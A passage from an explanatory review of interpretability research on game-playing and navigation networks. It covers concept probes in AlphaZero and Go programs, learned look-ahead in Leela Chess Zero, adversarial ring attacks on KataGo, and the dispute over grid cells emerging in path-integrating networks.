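where $\hat c_n$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar c$ is the concept's average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts they rescaled accuracy in the same way, so 50% correct became 0 and 90% became 0.8.

They repeated this for every layer and for many saved versions of the network, and plotted the scores on a grid with layers on one axis and training steps on the other. They called the result a what-when-where plot.

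All of these concepts are functions of the position, so the input already contains the information needed to compute them, and the network cannot add to it. A higher score at a later layer therefore means that the network has put the information into a form from which a simple weighted sum can recover the concept. To measure that gain, the researchers also trained probes directly on the input. As a further check, they trained probes to predict random numbers.

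### What the probes could read

The scores varied a great deal between concepts:

| Concept | Result |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total evaluation of the position | $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten layers, from 64,000 training steps on |
| Whether the opponent could capture the player's queen | High accuracy |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | High accuracy, rising throughout the network |
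| Stockfish's overall score for threats | Fairly low; highest in an early layer, then falls sharply |
| Number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop | Low even at its best |
| One player's piece count | High everywhere, even from the input |

The total evaluation is perhaps the least surprising success, since Stockfish's programmers wrote it to estimate who is winning and AlphaZero's value output learned to predict the same thing. The checkmate threat is more interesting because detecting it requires the network to account for what the opponent could do next. McGrath and colleagues concluded that the network itself calculates at least one move ahead and doesn't leave all such calculation to the tree search.

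Low scores are harder to interpret. The L1 penalty makes a probe use few activations, so it may miss a concept that the network spreads over many squares. The concepts with low scores disproportionately involved pawns, and a board usually has more pawns than any other type of piece. The probe for overall threats may also have scored low because AlphaZero weighs individual threats differently from Stockfish. Where a score fell in the later layers, the network may have used the information and then discarded it, or encoded it in a way that a linear probe cannot read.

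The network's layout partly explains why other scores rise gradually. Each convolution combines only neighbouring squares, so information about a bishop at one end of a diagonal needs several layers to reach the other end. When the researchers split the activations into recurring patterns without concept labels, one pattern in the first layer tracked diagonal moves of up to three squares.

The researchers also found a pattern in the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total evaluation was furthest off. In 12 of them the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. The errors reflected a difference between the two programs. Stockfish's evaluation can leave out such a capture because a separate part of the program calculates exchanges to the end, while AlphaZero's network has to take it into account itself.

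### A burst of learning

Many concepts became easier to detect in the network starting at about 32,000 training steps, and its play also changed rapidly around then. For roughly the first 25,000 steps, the policy gave White's 20 possible first moves about equal probability. It then quickly began to favour the two most popular human choices, which advance the pawn in front of the king or the queen by two squares. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the combined probability of four standard replies to the king's-pawn opening rose from 20% to 80%.

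McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's value output from Stockfish's concepts. Material began to matter at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000. When they used only piece counts, the weights settled near the values beginners learn, such as three pawns for a knight and nine for a queen.

Kramnik's judgement roughly matched this order. Before seeing the other results, he studied 100 games from each of several matches between successive versions of the network. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 mainly because it evaluated material better, and that the version at 64,000 evaluated king safety better. Kramnik was one of the paper's authors, but his judgement is still useful evidence because he based it on games, not activations.

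The researchers suggest that the network had to learn roughly what pieces are worth before it could gain an advantage from good openings. The timing fits that explanation but does not establish cause, because many things changed at once. The exact training step at which these changes occur also depends on settings such as how often self-play switches to a newer network.

The concepts developed very similarly in a second training run, but the choice of opening moves varied more between runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of four runs gave about 90% of the probability to a knight move in reply, while the other two gave almost as much to a pawn move. Both replies are sound, so a network gains little by preferring one. Material and king safety matter in any game, which may be why they appeared in both of the runs that the researchers probed.

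### Reading a concept is not proof of its use

McGrath and colleagues warned that their probes measure only correlation. A probe for king safety might instead detect something that usually accompanies a safe king. Even if it does detect king safety, the network may not use that concept to choose a move. The value predictions don't show whether it does, because they relate Stockfish's numbers to AlphaZero's output without examining the activations in between.

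Changing only one concept in a chess position is difficult. If a queen is shielding its king from a rook, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, which changes two concepts at once. Editing the network's activations avoids this problem, but may put the network into a state that no real position would produce.

Testing for a list of human concepts also cannot find anything the researchers did not think to include. The search for recurring patterns produced 720 patterns, 36 for each block, and the researchers could not explain most of those in the later layers.

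### Searching for concepts people lack

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, later published in *PNAS*), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for knowledge in AlphaZero that human players might not have. They started from positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve something the program had learned late in training.

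For each position, they compared the line of play that the tree search preferred with lines it had rejected. They assumed that some concept explained the preference and corresponded to a direction in the network's activations $z$. They looked for a vector $v$, with as few non-zero entries as possible, for which $v\cdot z$ was higher at each step of the preferred line than in the rejected ones. If the point of a plan was to avoid something, they reversed the comparison.

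The researchers first checked the method on known concepts. In one late layer, the vectors ordered new examples correctly 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for themes from a set of strategy puzzles, and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. Adding a strategy vector to the activations helped AlphaZero's policy solve puzzles on that theme, so at least some of these vectors influence its moves. That experiment did not include the newly discovered concepts.

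The new vectors then had to pass two filters:

1. **Teachability.** The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained this student to copy the final version's policy on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. A concept was teachable if these examples helped more than random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
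2. **Novelty.** They collected the activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and extracted the main directions in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed its vector better than the human ones did, however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

Together, the filters kept about 17 of every 1,000 candidates. Of the two, the novelty filter is the weaker test of what people know. A direction passes it by fitting positions from AlphaZero's games better than positions from human games, but a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up in play.

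### Four grandmasters and 156 puzzles

Schut and colleagues turned the remaining concepts into puzzles for Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and part of its calculation, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

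The researchers published percentages without saying which player had which score. The numbers of puzzles below follow from those percentages:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which tempted Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king, and in one continuation White could then give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still stand better. Schut and colleagues acknowledged that players already know how to provoke such weaknesses, but thought the queen sacrifice might be new. The grandmaster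 solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first, and two of four afterwards.

All four players improved, and together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. If the two sets of puzzles were equally hard, luck alone would not often produce such a large gain. But the researchers said the difficulty may have varied, and the fourth player improved by only one puzzle.

The study also had no control group. The researchers compared concept puzzles with random positions from AlphaZero's games when they taught the student network, but not when they taught the grandmasters. The grandmasters may have learned what kind of move AlphaZero tends to play without learning any particular concept. The results therefore suggest that top players can learn something from AlphaZero's analysis in one short course. They are much weaker evidence that the players learned the concepts in the vectors,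 or that those concepts were new to chess.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, gave researchers a better opportunity to test what a chess network uses to choose moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied its policy network without the tree search to find out whether the network looks ahead to future moves or relies entirely on rules of thumb about the current position.

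Jenner and colleagues studied a version of Leela that is a transformer with a separate vector of activations for each of the 64 squares. Attention heads move information between the squares. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a much weaker network did not. In one example, White gives up a knight, a pawn captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the checkmate is the third move.

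To find where Leela kept the relevant information, the researchers used activation patching. They made a small change to the position, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the winning move without much affecting the weaker network's choice. They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If this made the winning move much less likely, the replaced activations had held information that Leela needed.

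In the tenth layer, the square where the third move would land was unusually important. Patching it reduced the log-odds of the winning first move by 1.88 on average, which would turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Patching the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, reduced the log-odds by an average of only 0.55.

One attention head in the twelfth layer often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting the single number that controlled this connection to zero lowered the log-odds of the winning move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

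They also trained a probe that compares pairs of squares. Given the square where the first move lands, it predicted the third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights. Unlike McGrath's study, this one also intervened on the information it probed for, which gives much stronger evidence that the network uses that information.

Jenner and colleagues chose difficult puzzles that Leela had solved and that had one clear best line, and they did not claim that it looks ahead in every position. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles, where removing the single connection in the twelfth layer had less effect than removing the rest. They had not worked out the network's full procedure or tested whether it compares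 alternative lines.

Cruz (2025) continued this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. He found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and he found some evidence that it processes more than one possible sequence of moves. Its look-ahead behavior depends strongly on the position.

### Finding the right move and playing another

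In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) repeated the three main experiments on puzzles that Leela fails. They passed each layer's activations through the network's final policy calculation to see which move it would have chosen at that point. They found thousands of "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not.

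Signs of look-ahead along the best line also appeared in these puzzles, which Leela got wrong. The third move's square was again important, and removing the same attention connection made the winning move less likely. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Jenner and colleagues had left out puzzles that Leela got wrong because they had no reason to expect the best line to appear there.

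Sandmann and colleagues argue that the last layers override the solution because these layers favour safe play. In their main set of forgotten puzzles, 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, but the network usually chose a quiet move. When the researchers changed the activations near the end of the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

That result is not conclusive, because puzzle solutions often involve sacrifices, so making the network play more boldly should help even where it has forgotten nothing. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change solved 62.4% of the forgotten ones, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. The higher figure for forgotten puzzles supports the explanation, although the network may have been closer to solving these from the start. The researchers had not worked out how the last layers produce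 the preference for safety.

The training objective does not seem to explain the forgotten puzzles. When the researchers ran the training search on them, it gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average, so training on these positions would have pushed the policy towards the solution. But such positions are rare in self-play and probably never came up. In ordinary games, removing the last layer lowered the network's rating in the researchers' tournament from 2,268 to 1,670, roughly the difference between a strong club player and an average one.

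## Go knowledge found by AlphaGo and its successors

People can infer what a game-playing program has learned by studying its moves or by inspecting its weights and activations. Experts changed how they play backgammon after studying the moves of a self-taught program, long before anyone probed a chess network. Researchers have studied Go programs in both ways, and their results also show how much both methods can miss.

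### TD-Gammon and the opening move

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, described a neural network that learned to evaluate backgammon positions by playing against itself. After each turn, training changed the weights by

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k,$$

where $Y_t$ is the network's estimate of the result at turn $t$ and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If the estimate rises from one turn to the next, the formula also raises the estimates for earlier positions, and $\lambda$ determines how quickly this correction fades. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of the next estimate.

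The first networks received only the number of pieces at each location. The best of them, with 40 hidden units and 200,000 training games, played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. The weights into its hidden units formed organised patterns that roughly matched features a programmer might have designed. This early finding rests only on how the weights looked.

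The behavioural evidence had more influence. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had responded to certain opening rolls by "slotting", which exposes a piece to attack in the hope of quickly building a strong position. In 1992 the former world champion Bill Robertie published an analysis by TD-Gammon that favoured "splitting" the two rearmost pieces instead. The program had played out both options thousands of times with different dice. A few top players tried splitting and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play. But the released versions of TD-Gammon also received Neurogammon's hand-made features, so the discovery did not come from a network given only the raw board.

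Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver described "lingering disappointment" that several attempts in Othello, Go and chess had not repeated TD-Gammon's success. One Go network in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go* needed 659,000 games to narrowly beat a weak public program. Tesauro suspected that dice had helped TD-Gammon by forcing it into varied positions. He warned that without dice, a program might explore only a narrow part of the game and develop a terrible strategy that works only against itself.

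### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

AlphaGo had separate policy and value networks, whereas AlphaZero has one network with two outputs. The policy network had first learned to predict the moves of human experts. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished professionals. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten the year before, said on a page published by the Barbican Centre that no experienced player would have chosen it. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would choose it at one in ten thousand. DeepMind quotes Lee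 as saying that the move convinced him AlphaGo was creative.

The search explains how the program could play a move that it rated so unlikely. At each step it explores the move with the highest sum of two numbers, its average evaluation so far and a bonus. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the bonus in a later version, whose rule is almost identical, as

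$$U(s,a) = c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $P(s,a)$ is the policy network's probability for move $a$ in position $s$, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried a move, and $c$ is a constant. If the search has tried two moves equally often, one with a probability of 20% gets 2,000 times the bonus of one with a probability of 0.01%. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, katbailey points out that move 37 must therefore have had a very high evaluation. Part of that evaluation came from the value network, which had learned from AlphaGo's games against itself.

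The one-in-ten-thousand figure measures how unusual the move was, not its quality. The move also doesn't show which features of the position led to the high evaluation.

### What AlphaGo Zero learned, and when

AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues presented in 2017, learned only by self-play, as AlphaZero later did. After three days and 4.9 million games of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. The researchers also trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. This network predicted professional moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

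Human players have developed many joseki, which are standard sequences of moves in a corner. Silver and colleagues recorded when several of them first appeared in AlphaGo Zero's games and which sequences it played most often. It most often played a weak corner move after 10 hours of training and a sequence common among professionals after 47 hours. It later switched to a previously unknown variation.

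AlphaGo Zero found the human sequences without examples of them, which suggests that they are natural responses to the rules of Go. Its later shift to the new variation is weaker evidence that the variation is better, because the timeline follows a single training run, and AlphaZero's choice of chess openings varied between runs.

In *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), Silver and Hassabis wrote that the program had accumulated thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days. But it learned in a different order from people. Silver and colleagues were surprised that it understood ladders, which are among the first things people learn, only much later in training.

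A ladder begins when a group, say White's, has one liberty left. White extends to that point, which gives the group two liberties. Black fills one of them, so White has to extend again, and the chase continues in a diagonal zigzag across the board. If it reaches the edge, White loses the group. If it first meets another white stone, the group usually escapes. The outcome can therefore depend on a single stone on the far side of the board.

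A contributor to the Computer-go mailing list (2017) suggested two reasons for the delay in learning ladders. The first, that understanding ladders matters less when the opponent doesn't understand them, applies to every concept early in self-play. The second is more specific to ladders. A convolutional network needs many layers to follow a ladder, as it does to follow a bishop's long diagonal in chess, and it can't easily learn ladders by starting with simple cases. The contributor did not test either explanation.

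All of this evidence concerns the program as a whole. A larger AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, and a gap of 200 points means the stronger player wins about 75% of games. A good move may therefore come more from search during the game than from what the network had learned.

### Go terms inside the networks

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, looked for human concepts inside Go-playing networks. They collected 9,524 games played on a full-size board, on which volunteers had written 458,182 comments for weaker players. They trained linear probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contained each of 30 common Go terms.

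They probed two networks. One had learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and played at a good amateur level. The other belonged to ELF OpenGo, an open-source program that learned by self-play, much like AlphaGo Zero. The score was the chance that a probe ranks a random position whose comment contains the word above a random position whose comment does not, so guessing gives 0.5. For each word, Tomlin and colleagues reported the best layer:

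| Term | Meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Standard local sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko | Repeated capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Empty space that a group surrounds | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Alive | Safe from capture | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Sente | Initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
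| Up | Towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Some of the low scores reflect the comments more than the networks. Reviewers often don't mention an eye that both players can see, and the word "up" has many ordinary meanings. When the researchers used rules to find four patterns directly on the board, the probes averaged 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for ELF OpenGo. These patterns were easiest to read in early layers, and the words from comments in later ones.

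The Go terms were significantly more predictable than 60 ordinary control words. But one control word, "opponents", scored 0.85 and 0.89, well above "atari" and "eye", probably because it tends to appear in comments on certain kinds of position. So a high score for a word does not establish that the network represents the word's meaning. Tomlin and colleagues did not claim that the networks use this information to choose moves.

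Ladders had the lowest scores of the four board patterns, which fits with AlphaGo Zero learning them late. Even a perfect score would have shown little about whether a network understands ladders, because the probe did not test whether it could tell who would win one. The rule for labeling ladders marked any move that takes a group from one liberty to exactly two, except at the edge of the board. Such a move is only one step of the chase and can be recognized from nearby stones.

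### Groups that form a ring

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) searched for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacker in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, but it could use KataGo's network to predict the replies. It first won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. The researchers blocked this method and trained a new attacker, which found a more serious weakness.

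The new attacker leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones around some of the attacker's stones, and then captures the ring from outside. A person would see the danger and avoid it, but KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

The attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. More search, measured in visits to positions per move, helped KataGo but did not solve the problem:

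| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. The attacker loses to amateurs but beats KataGo by exploiting this weakness, and people can learn to do the same. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

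### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from positions taken during a ring attack, and later raised that share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against that network, the attacker won 47% of games even when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

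Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair on later versions of KataGo and tried two more. One was to alternate between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other was to replace the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new attackers against each defence:

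| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Modified ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same network | Separately trained ring attacker | 512 | 81% |
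| Vision transformer | Modified ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack exploited a new weakness that did not involve a ring of stones. KataGo needlessly gave up two stones and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits. But each network resisted the attacks it had trained on much better than it resisted the next variation. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, though a person would find them about equally easy to defend against. This suggests that the networks learned to recognise particular kinds of ring but did not learn a general way to judge whether a ring is safe.

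KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local test of whether a group is safe, which then fails on large groups. The vision transformer result is evidence against that explanation, though Tseng and colleagues say a much deeper transformer might do better. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because training against an opponent with the same blind spot does little to correct it, a concern similar to Tesauro's 1995 warning. Their experiments do not isolate this cause, since they did not train a comparable program without self-play.

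### Why the probes could not have found it

Human players have also used the ring attack to beat ELF OpenGo, the program in which Tomlin and colleagues had found traces of "eye", "alive" and "atari". The attack does not contradict their findings, because their probes measured average performance on ordinary games, where such rings are rare. If one position in 10,000 contained a ring and a network misjudged them all, its accuracy would fall by only 0.01 percentage points. Finding a familiar concept in a network is therefore no evidence that the network applies it correctly everywhere or knows everything about the game.

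Wang and colleagues learned more from inspecting KataGo's network once they knew what to look for. They compared its activations on a position containing a ring with those on the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. The activations were similar in layer 25 but differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26. Training on ring positions had changed the same channels. This links the channels to the weakness but does not prove that they cause it.

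A longer list of Go terms might not have helped. None of the 30 terms that Tomlin and colleagues used refers to a ring-shaped group, probably because people do not need a separate concept for one when they can count its liberties like any other group's.

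## Grid cells in navigation networks and the designer's share

AlphaZero's training signal did not include king safety or the value of a queen. In 2018 two groups reported that networks trained to track their position had developed the grid-cell pattern known from animal brains, and they thought it had also formed without their help. Critics later argued that in most such networks the pattern came from the signals researchers had trained the networks to produce.

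### Grid cells and path integration

A grid cell is a neuron that fires only when an animal is in certain places, which form a triangular lattice across the floor. Each place has six nearest neighbours arranged in a hexagon, so researchers also call the pattern hexagonal. Grid cells lie in the entorhinal cortex, which is connected to the hippocampus. The hippocampus contains place cells, which typically fire when the animal is at one or a few irregularly placed spots. Grid cells form groups called modules. Cells in a module share the same spacing, which grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next.

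Many neuroscientists think grid cells serve path integration, tracking one's position from one's own movements. Someone who walks three metres east and four metres north in the dark can work out that the starting point is five metres away. A network can do the same by adding up velocity over time.

### Two networks with grid-like units

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks of 100 units on an animal's simulated walks. At every step, the network received the animal's speed and direction and was trained to output the animal's position as x- and y-coordinates. Some units became active when the animal was at points on a regular lattice, while others responded along a wall or in parallel bands. The lattices surprised the researchers because they had put nothing periodic into the network.

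The network's lattices only loosely matched those in the brain. Each pattern repeated only a few times, and in square arenas the lattices were rectangular, whereas rats have triangular ones even in square boxes. The lattices also appeared only when Cueva and Wei added noise to the units and a "metabolic cost", a penalty on the squared activations.

At DeepMind, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) used a different target in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*. Their network had to reproduce the activations of simulated place cells and of cells that track head direction. Each simulated place cell was most active at its own random spot, and its activation fell off in a bell curve around it. A recurrent layer fed a layer of 512 units, which fed the outputs. During training, dropout silenced a random half of the 512 units at each step.

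Of the 512 units, 129 (25.2%) had a significantly hexagonal pattern. The average over 100 retrainings was 23%. The grid spacings clustered around 47, 70 and 106 cm, with ratios of about 1.5, much like the modules in rodents. Grid-like units appeared only with dropout or a similar constraint, yet DeepMind announced that they had "spontaneously emerged within the network".

Banino and colleagues also tested whether a larger system used these units. They trained an agent that stored the activations of the 512-unit layer whenever it reached a goal, then used them to find its way back. When the researchers replaced the stored activations with those for another location, the agent went straight there and circled where the goal should have been. Silencing the most grid-like units in the stored activations hurt navigation more than silencing others. This is fairly good evidence that the agent used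 the grid-like units, but it doesn't explain why they formed.

### How a target can determine the pattern

In 2019 Ben Sorscher and colleagues proposed a theory of when grids form. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues restated it step by step in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), but disputed how much it explains.

Let $p_i(x)$ be the activation that output unit $i$ should have at position $x$. With $n$ output units, the table

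$$\Sigma(x,x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(x)\,p_i(x')$$

records how similar the targets are at two positions. Now let $g$ be the pattern of one hidden unit's activation across the arena. If the output weights adjust much faster than the hidden units, and the hidden patterns keep a fixed size and do not overlap, then gradient descent changes $g$ according to

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = \Sigma g - \lambda g,$$

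where $\lambda$ keeps its size in check. The strongest eigenvector of $\Sigma$ grows fastest. If the similarity of the targets depends only on the distance between two positions, the eigenvectors are waves, for the same reason that the word vectors for months form a circle. Each wave grows according to how strongly it is present in the shape of the target.

A wave that repeats every $L$ centimetres has $k = 2\pi/L$. In a bell curve of width $\sigma$, its strength is $e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2}$, which is greatest at $k=0$. That "wave" is a flat pattern with no grid. Suppose instead that the target is a narrow bell curve minus a wider one with the same total, so that it has a positive centre and a negative surround. With widths $\sigma_E$ and $\sigma_I$, the strength becomes

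$$e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2} - e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2},$$

which is zero for the flat pattern and peaks at

$$k^2 = \frac{2\ln(\sigma_I^2/\sigma_E^2)}{\sigma_I^2-\sigma_E^2}.$$

For widths of 12 and 24 cm, the strongest wave repeats about every 78 cm. Doubling both widths doubles that distance.

Waves of this length can run in any direction, so their length alone does not determine the lattice. Sorscher and colleagues showed that keeping activations from going negative favours combinations of three equally strong waves at 60 degrees to one another, which add up to a triangular lattice.

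This derivation uses neither velocity nor path integration. Sorscher's team also obtained grids in a shallow network that received no velocity signal and whose only task was to reproduce these targets.

### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to path integrate and checked how often grids appeared. They varied the network type, the squashing function, the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), the dropout, the random seed and the target. Most of the networks learned the task, which meant locating the animal to within 10 cm. Of those, fewer than 10% had possible grid units, even though a network needed only one unit with a high enough grid score to count.

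That percentage is not the probability that path integration produces grids, because it depends on the mix of settings. Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated their search around settings that had produced grids before, which should have made grids more common. The comparison between targets is more informative:

| Training target | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| x- and y-coordinates | None |
| Distance and angle | None |
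| Bell curves | No better than smoothed random noise |
| Narrow bell curve minus a wide one of equal height | None |
| The same, with heights in the range the theory allows | As good as the next row in 1 of 1,086 runs |
| Difference of softmaxes | Yes, at suitable widths |
| Difference of softmaxes, with several spots of varying width per output unit | None |

A softmax rescales a set of activations so that they add up to 1. Subtracting a wide softmax from a narrow one therefore involves two curves with approximately equal totals, as in the 78 cm example. If the curves have equal heights instead, the wide one has the larger total and the flat pattern is strongest again. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the papers from Sorscher's group described targets with equal heights, but the group's code used the difference of softmaxes.

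The last row shows that the task didn't require grid cells. Real place cells fire over areas of varying width, and often at several spots. When the researchers gave the targets these properties, the networks tracked position equally well but developed no grid cells.

The grids in each network typically had a single spacing, which increased with the width of the target, as the formula predicts. Real grid cells have several spacings at once. In Schaeffer's summary of the study, a width of 12 cm worked well, but 11 and 13 cm did not.

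These results apply less directly to the two 2018 papers. Schaeffer and colleagues' main list of varied settings includes dropout and a penalty on large weights, but not the noise and metabolic cost that Cueva and Wei found essential, so the absence of grids with coordinate targets is not a failed replication of Cueva and Wei's result. For Banino's network, Schaeffer and colleagues agreed that the grids disappear without dropout. They also cited an earlier criticism by Sorscher's group that the network's hexagonal patterns were indistinguishable from smoothed noise. Smoothing random noise leaves blobs of similar size, and a few will form a rough hexagon by chance.

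### The reply and the remaining dispute

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that the 11,000 networks confirmed their theory. They wrote that grids "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should" and fail to appear when it predicts they should not. On this view, a sweep that includes many unsuitable targets will find few grids.

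But the theory implies that path integration is not enough to produce grids. The summary of the theory's 2022 journal version still attributed the grids to path integration and non-negative activations, and Schaeffer and colleagues objected that it left out the targets. They are right about this, since a reader of that summary would expect grids in networks that should have none under the theory.

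Whether the theory predicts grids reliably even for suitable targets is a separate question. In their 2023 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues gave several reasons for doubt:

- Most networks whose targets met the theory's condition still had no grids, and the outcome could change with the random seed.
- Preventing negative activations made patterns more hexagonal, but it made square patterns more common too.
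- Sorscher and colleagues had shown that grids are robust for target widths from 11 to 13 cm. When the critics repeated their own sweep from 8 to 20 cm with networks of the same size, the grids were again highly sensitive to width.

The two sides also disagree about plain bell-curve targets, which are easier to defend as a model of place cells. Sorscher's group released code that produced square lattices from them, using a network like Banino's with 50% dropout. Schaeffer and colleagues found that reducing the dropout or changing the optimiser removed the lattices without making the network worse at tracking position.

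Resemblance to real neurons hasn't settled the matter either. In 2021 Aran Nayebi and colleagues found that networks of this kind predicted recordings from a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that this is simply because the networks have more varied patterns of activity, from which a regression can build a match. Across five types of network, they found that those whose activations varied in more independent directions predicted the recordings better, but they cautioned that this evidence was preliminary.

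Later work has mostly added requirements to path integration. In *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023), hexagonal grids depended on a rule that a step of a given length must change the network's activations by the same amount whatever its direction. Schaeffer's group obtained several grid-cell modules without any place-cell targets by training networks to path integrate and to keep their codes for different places far apart. Such an objective still reflects a theory about what grid cells are for, but unlike a centre-surround target, it does not set the grid spacing in advance.

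Papers still claim that grid cells emerge spontaneously. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) reports hexagonal patterns in a network that had to path integrate and predict its own future sensory state, and stresses that grid cells were not built into its architecture. But the 2022 critique was mainly about targets, so leaving grid cells out of the architecture does not answer it. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) finds that connecting a network that develops grid cells to one that develops place cells does not produce both, and proposes a different model that does.

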